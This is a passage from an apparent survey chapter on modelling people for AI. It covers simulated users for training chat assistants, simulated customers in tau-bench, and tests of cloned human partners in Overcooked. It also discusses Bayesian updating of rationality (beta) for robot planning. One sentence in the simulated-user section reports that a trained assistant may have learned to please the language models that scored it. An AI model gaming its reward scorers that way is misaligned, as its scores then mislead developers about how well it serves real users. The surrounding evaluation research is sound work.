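| Role-player | 14 | 55% | 53.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 14 | 60% | 56.6% |
| Role-player, real first message and personas | 14 | 61% | 57.7% |
| The same, newer language model | 14 | 60% | 57.5% |
| The same, newer language model | 32 | 63% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 | 68% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 | 68% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 32 | 75% | 64.8% |

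Starting from a real message helped more than adding personas. Switching to a newer or larger role-playing model made no statistically significant difference, but the largest fine-tuned simulator produced a clearly better assistant than the smaller ones. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned simulator captures real users' messages more accurately. The fine-tuned simulator's cross-entropy did fall as its size increased.

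WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned user somewhat, because both draw on conversations from WildChat users. That may be one reason the advantage was larger there than with the 283 participants. Training with the fine-tuned user rather than the simplest role-player raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the answer depends less on the user.

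### Testing with a different simulated user

In Overcooked, agents that did well with their training partners often did badly with others. Suh and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they paired each assistant with simulated users it had not been trained with. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the same language models that supplied the training reward.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
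|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

With the simplest role-player as the partner, the three trained assistants look almost equally good, so a developer who tested only with that partner would have no reason to collect human data. Differences appear with the fine-tuned users, including one fitted to later conversations with other assistants, and they grow during the conversation. With a fine-tuned partner, every assistant tracked did worse in later turns, but an assistant trained with a role-player declined more.

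The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user ranked first in these tests, as it did with real people, but the tests overstated the benefit of training with a role-player. When tested with a fine-tuned partner, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points more than the untrained one, yet people liked the two equally. Part of the difference may be because the tests covered many kinds of request, while the study with people covered only writing. The assistant may also have learned to please the language models that scored it, a flaw in the reward that a more realistic simulated user would not correct.

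Fine-tuned simulated users have the usual weaknesses of clones. Suh and colleagues' model sometimes repeated its previous message, so they had it try again with more randomness, much as Carroll and colleagues had done with simulated cooks that got stuck. As training changes the assistant, the conversations also become less like the recorded ones. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and running it for only a few turns, or collecting new conversations with the updated assistant, as in DAgger. With short simulations, however, an assistant may not learn to ask a clarifying question if the benefit comes several turns later.

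### Simulated customers who are too easy to help

Researchers also use simulated users to test AI agents that carry out tasks. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The agent in the main experiment was GPT-5.2. When the researchers switched the agent to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranking of simulated customers by similarity to people stayed largely the same.

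The simulated customers were generally too polite and wrote too much. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also gave too much information at once. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer gave a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message.

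They were also too cooperative. When something went wrong, people complained or accused the agent of being unreasonable, whereas simulated customers tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o changed approach in 19% of its messages, compared with 8% for people. (The researchers counted such reactions by matching words and phrases across whole conversations, so these figures are approximate and include reactions to things other than the agent's mistakes.)

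As a result, tests with simulated customers usually overestimated the agent's performance. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and 77.8% with the easiest simulated customer. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details can still pass if the customer always provides them unprompted.

Even the figure for people depends on a doubtful measure of success. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in exactly the expected state. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. GPT-5.1's ratings of the conversations also differed from people's. It was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete, but much too generous about how human the agent seemed and whether a customer would use it again.

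Four of the 31 simulated customers were models fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human. They scored between 47 and 67 on an index of similarity to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76 and one group of people scored about 93 against another. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following detailed instructions about what the customer wants, rather than to realistic behaviour.

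This seems to contradict Suh and colleagues' results, especially since one of the four, UserLM-8B, also learned from WildChat. But people chatting with a general assistant behave differently from customers with a booking to change. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, and Suh and colleagues expect that their own fine-tuned user would struggle on τ-bench for similar reasons. A developer who wants to imitate customers needs recordings of customers, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested a model fine-tuned on people doing these tasks. Their participants were also following written instructions about an imaginary booking, so customers with real money at stake may be even less patient.

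Better instructions alone did not easily make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5 mini. On 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but the similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with real people. Personas did help Suh and colleagues train a better assistant, perhaps by making the practice partners more varied, as in Fictitious Co-Play, even if no single persona was much like a real user.

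## Checking a human model before and during use

A simulated customer can sound human and still be much easier to satisfy than a real one, so reading samples of a model's behaviour is a poor way to judge it. A designer can start with checks that need only recordings, and run the more expensive tests with human participants after the model has passed.

### Predicting people and situations left out of the data

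Before fitting the model, the designer sets some recordings aside and later measures the model's cross-entropy on them. It is better to set aside all of a person's recordings than single moves. A model fitted to most of one player's moves has already learned that player's habits, so its score on the remaining moves is weak evidence of how well it will predict someone new. If the model must work in new kitchens, the designer should also set aside all the recordings from one kitchen.

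The usual baseline is uniform guessing, which scores ln 6, or 1.79, when there are six possible actions. This is easy to beat. Suppose people wait 60% of the time and divide the rest of their moves equally among the other five actions. A model that always predicts these frequencies scores 1.32 without any information about the kitchen. A useful model has to score lower than that, and it should also predict well when the designer excludes the waiting moves.

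When one player makes 1,200 moves in a session, those moves are not independent, so Laidlaw and Dragan calculated their margins of error across sessions.

A good score here means the model predicts the next move in states people reach. An AI that plans with the model may still do badly, since more accurate predictions can lead to worse plans.

### Testing whether the noise is really noise

A model can match how often a group chooses each option and still miss every individual's habits. If a person's earlier choices help predict the next one even when the state and reward function are known, the person's errors are not independent, contrary to the assumption of noisy optimality.

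The simplest test uses states that the same person reached several times. The designer notes each choice that the model rated as unlikely, and compares how often the person repeated it with how often the model predicts they would. For the commuter's four days on route A, rated at 12% each, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 5,000. A run like this means little if the designer searched thousands of people to find it, because the model predicts about one such run among 5,000 commuters. Among 20 commuters it predicts only 0.004 runs on average, so finding one is strong evidence against the model.

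Errors can also recur because some people are more careless than others. Suppose half the people make an error 2% of the time and the other half 22% of the time, for an average of 12%. After one error, the chance that the same person makes another is about 20%, even though nobody has a habit. The designer can tell carelessness from habit by looking at which errors recur, since someone with a habit keeps choosing the same worse option, while a careless person's errors are spread over all of them.

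In larger tasks, people rarely return to exactly the same state. The designer can then fit two predictors, one of which also receives the person's earlier actions, and compare them on held-out sessions. A simulation by Laidlaw and Dragan shows why this comparison needs a control. Each simulated apple picker had a usual direction round an obstacle, which it took between 50% and 100% of the time. The Boltzmann policy distribution, which learns from earlier actions, predicted the most consistent pickers particularly well. But it also beat ordinary noisy optimality at 50%, where there was no usual direction to learn, because the pickers never turned back halfway and noisy optimality gave them some chance of doing so.

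One possible control is to give the predictor another person's history. If it predicts just as well, its advantage did not come from personal habits. The same test works on a clone without memory. Even if the person's own history clearly improves the predictions, the test does not explain why the person repeats a choice. A commuter who keeps taking route A may like it or may not know that route B exists.

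### Letting the model run

The next check is to run the model through whole sessions and compare them with people's, starting with scores and speed. In Minecraft, for example, the clones that were best at predicting single actions built far too slowly.

A model's habits need to be compared with people's separately. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues plot each player's share of the onions put into pots against their share of the deliveries, for recorded people and for cloned players in three kitchens. The clones covered only part of the range that people did, so the usual cloned partners leave out some of the ways people divide the work.

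An average can hide differences among players. A clone that always does half the cooking has the same average as a group in which half the players do all of it and half do none. The designer should therefore compare the spread of each measure as well. A sensible yardstick, taken from Simmons and colleagues' spacecraft study, is the difference between two random halves of the human group.

The two shares leave out pauses and collisions, and they depend on the partner as well as the player. Rollouts with a humanlike partner also can't show how the model will respond to an AI that behaves unlike anyone in the recorded data.

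### Testing the AI with unfamiliar partners

After training an AI partner with the human model, the designer can pair it with models it did not train with. Kang and colleagues paired each agent with a copy of itself, with agents trained by the same method from other random starting points, and with agents trained by other methods. The table gives scores for the first two pairings.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent, own copy | Self-play agent, separately trained partner | State-blocking agent, own copy | State-blocking agent, separately trained partner |
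|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

In Forced Coordination, the self-play agent looks slightly better than its rival until it is paired with an unfamiliar partner. In a fifth kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 500 with a copy of itself and 499 with other partners, so testing in that kitchen could not have exposed the problem.

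An agent's score with unfamiliar partners matters more than the size of the drop. In Counter Circuit, agents trained with a pool rewarded for varied behaviour dropped only from 87 to 83. The state-blocking agent dropped by 78 points but still scored twice as high as they did with unfamiliar partners.

A test partner may also be more familiar to the agent than it seems. Yu and colleagues wrote simple scripted partners, including one that covers the counters with onions, and checked that they differed from the training partners. They counted events in each partner's games, such as picking up a dish, and measured how far these counts were from those of the most similar partner. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the average distance was 1.90 for scripted partners and 0.70 for training partners, and the agents' scores differed most in this kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the distances were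 0.72 and 0.59, and the agents' scores were fairly close.

Tests of language assistants with unfamiliar simulated users also showed differences that had not appeared with a familiar one. But all these partners are programs, and an AI that does well with all of them can still fail with people.

### Why a cloned proxy is a weak judge

A cloned human proxy can stand in for people and play thousands of games overnight, but it is least trustworthy when the AI also trained with a clone. Both clones are often trained on the same recordings, so they have the same gaps. If the training clone wrongly steps aside for a robot that pushes ahead, the proxy may do so too, and the robot will score well. Unlike people, a proxy also doesn't adapt to its partner.

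Proxies and people sometimes disagree about which AI is better. Yu and colleagues tested their hidden-reward agent with both:

| Kitchen | With cloned proxies | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Hidden-reward agent ahead, 300 to 292 in one position and 217 to 204 in the other | About equal |
| Counter Circuit | About equal to the best rival, 107 to 109 and 107 to 111 | Hidden-reward agent significantly ahead |

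A designer who relied on the proxy would have expected the hidden-reward agent's advantage in the wrong kitchen. In Counter Circuit, this agent was better at working with people to pass onions across the middle counter. Clones of players in that kitchen had scored far below real people, so they may have used this strategy poorly.

Tests with proxies and tests with people often agree. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the state-blocking agent came first in all five kitchens with the proxies and again with people. Laidlaw and Dragan defend their use of a proxy by citing Carroll and colleagues' finding that proxy scores tracked scores with people well. A proxy can probably weed out bad partners, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two good ones. It would provide a better test if the designer fitted it to recordings of different people playing with an AI.

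### What to measure with real people

The score alone can miss a lot, so Kang and colleagues also used collisions per delivery and players' ratings of the teamwork in their 2026 study. Each participant played 35 one-minute games, covering seven agents in five kitchens, without knowing which agent they were playing with. The order varied between participants, so practice did not favour any one agent. The agents came from five training runs per method, which guards against one lucky run skewing the results.

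One-minute games with changing partners can't show how people adapt to a partner they know. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, also from 2026, reports a study in which people played 20 games with the same partner. After exclusions for inactivity, the study had 23 people playing with an AI and 18 pairs of people. The human-AI teams' scores stayed level, but the researchers think the people were probably still learning. The AI could do most of the work alone, which would have hidden any progress. In a questionnaire, participants said how much each partner had contributed and whether their partner seemed to be a person or an AI. Before playing, those with an AI partner had a simulated wait of 5 to 25 seconds, as if for another player.

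Counts of particular behaviours can help explain a score. In Yu and colleagues' kitchen with several recipes, much of the hidden-reward agent's lead came from the middle pot, where it collected 5.6 soups per game while the other agents collected between 1.3 and 2.0.

Testing an AI partner with people gives only indirect evidence about its human model, so the designer should also check the model's predictions against the new recordings from those tests.

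### Updating β during use

A model that passed every test can still fail with a particular person on a particular day. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as a measure of how far the robot should trust its model at the moment. The robot keeps a probability $b_t(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of β, and updates them after every move by Bayes' rule:

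$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \beta)\, b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(a_t \mid s_t, \beta')\, b_t(\beta')}$$

Here $P(a_t \mid s_t, \beta)$ is the probability of the move under the noisily optimal model. The robot's forecast averages the model's predictions over all values of β, weighting each value by its current probability.

Suppose a walker can step left, right or straight towards a known goal, and a sidestep is worth one point less than a step straight ahead. The robot considers only two values of β, 5 and 0.1, and initially treats them as equally likely.

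| | Probability that β is 5 | Forecast: straight | Forecast: left | Forecast: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 67% | 16% | 16% |
| After three steps straight | 96% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| After one step left | 31% | 55% | 23% | 23% |
| After another step left | 1% | 36% | 32% | 32% |

Two surprising steps are enough to make the robot leave room on both sides. But it has not learned that this walker tends to go left, so it gives left and right the same probability, although the walker has never stepped right.

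Old evidence can make the robot slow to react. After 100 steps straight ahead, this robot would need to see 27 sidesteps before it judged the low β more likely. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the probabilities slightly back towards equal after each observation.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the updating robot with one that fixed β at 10 and another that fixed it at 0.05:

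- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three did about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the updating robot generally kept further away from them than the others did, and also reached its own goal sooner.
- When people visited two known goals and then an unknown one, all three kept a similar distance, but the updating robot was several seconds faster.

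The walks were recordings, so the walkers could not react to the drone. The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision is above 1%, but the chance over the whole path can be higher. Ten independent moments at 1% each would give a total chance of nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to reduce this risk.

The method also works for learned predictors. A designer can give a clone a β by raising its probabilities to the power β and rescaling them to sum to 1. A β of 1 leaves the clone unchanged, and a β of 0 makes it guess uniformly. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies confidence updating to a neural network that predicts traffic. In one simulated scene, the network predicted that a car at a junction would stay put like the cars around it, but the car pulled out. With confidence updating, the robot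 car, travelling at 21 metres per second, detected the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, or about 2.3 seconds away. Without confidence updating, it detected the danger at 5.8 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

If the robot is unsure of a person's goal, it can keep a probability for every pair of goal and β. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this fast enough for a robot moving among several people. Earlier demonstrations had used slow robots and at most two people. The program runs on a graphics processor and simulates many possible walkers in parallel, each with a goal and a β drawn from the current probabilities. It makes 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as many as an equivalent program on an ordinary processor.

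### What a low β cannot tell the robot

β falls whenever a person's moves score badly under every goal on the robot's list. The person may be careless, or may be pursuing a goal that is not on the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, examined this with people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's list covered efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Each task had 12 demonstrations.

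| What people tried to do | On the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with a fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal, with a low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | In some demonstrations, the laptop goal with a high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from one demonstration, but the right goal from all 12 |

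Clumsiness alone greatly lowered β. One good demonstration of avoiding the laptop gave a β of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1, because two passed too close to it. A high β can also mislead. From the other starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred a high β for the wrong goal.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when the most likely β is below a threshold under every goal, the robot should stop and ask, though it can also ignore the input. In a separate test, 12 people pushed the moving arm to correct it. The estimated β was significantly higher when the correction concerned something on the robot's list. A robot with a fixed β would have learned from the other corrections too, and changed its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

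The test for repeated errors can narrow down their cause. A careless walker strays to both sides, while someone avoiding a spill strays in the same direction at the same place. If several people do this, the cause is probably something in the room. The test can't distinguish one person's habit from a goal missing from the list, so the robot may have to ask the person.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

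| Kind of model | Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Predicts single moves well but gets stuck or scores badly in rollouts | Errors compound in states nobody recorded | Record what people do in those states, start from an expert policy, or add planning |
| Imitation | Predicts recorded people much better than new ones | Too few people in the data | Record more people rather than more sessions with the same ones |
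| Imitation | Repeats its last action whatever changes around it | It copies the previous action | Withhold that input, then compare rollouts |
| Imitation | Every simulated person behaves like the average | Pooled data from people with different habits | Add the person's earlier choices or a hidden variable for style |
| Imitation | Does not react to the AI | The recordings contain no such partner | Record people with the current AI and refit |
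| Noisy optimality | Cross-entropy worse than uniform guessing | β too high, or no allowance for pauses | Refit β on this task and model pauses separately |
| Noisy optimality | One person keeps making the same unlikely choice | A habit, an option they don't know about, or a missing goal | Apply the noise to whole policies, check which options they know, or ask |
| Noisy optimality | Too many errors predicted on easy decisions and too few on hard ones | One β for all decisions | Let β depend on the state |
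| Noisy optimality | Predictions change when the designer splits one option into two | Near-duplicate options | Merge them or correct for similarity |
| Noisy optimality | β falls during use | A careless person or an incomplete list of goals | Leave more room, look for a repeated pattern, then ask |
| Clone with planning | Simulated people do better than real ones | Too weak a pull towards the clone | Raise λ and compare rollouts with people again |
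| Clone with planning | Infinite cross-entropy | Zero probability for an action that someone took | Give every action some probability |
| Noise over whole policies | Forecasts follow a habit the person has dropped | The model assumes that people never change policy | Give older observations less weight |
| Role-playing simulated user | Too polite, and gives all the details at once | The language model learned to be a good assistant | Fine-tune on recordings of the same kind of user |
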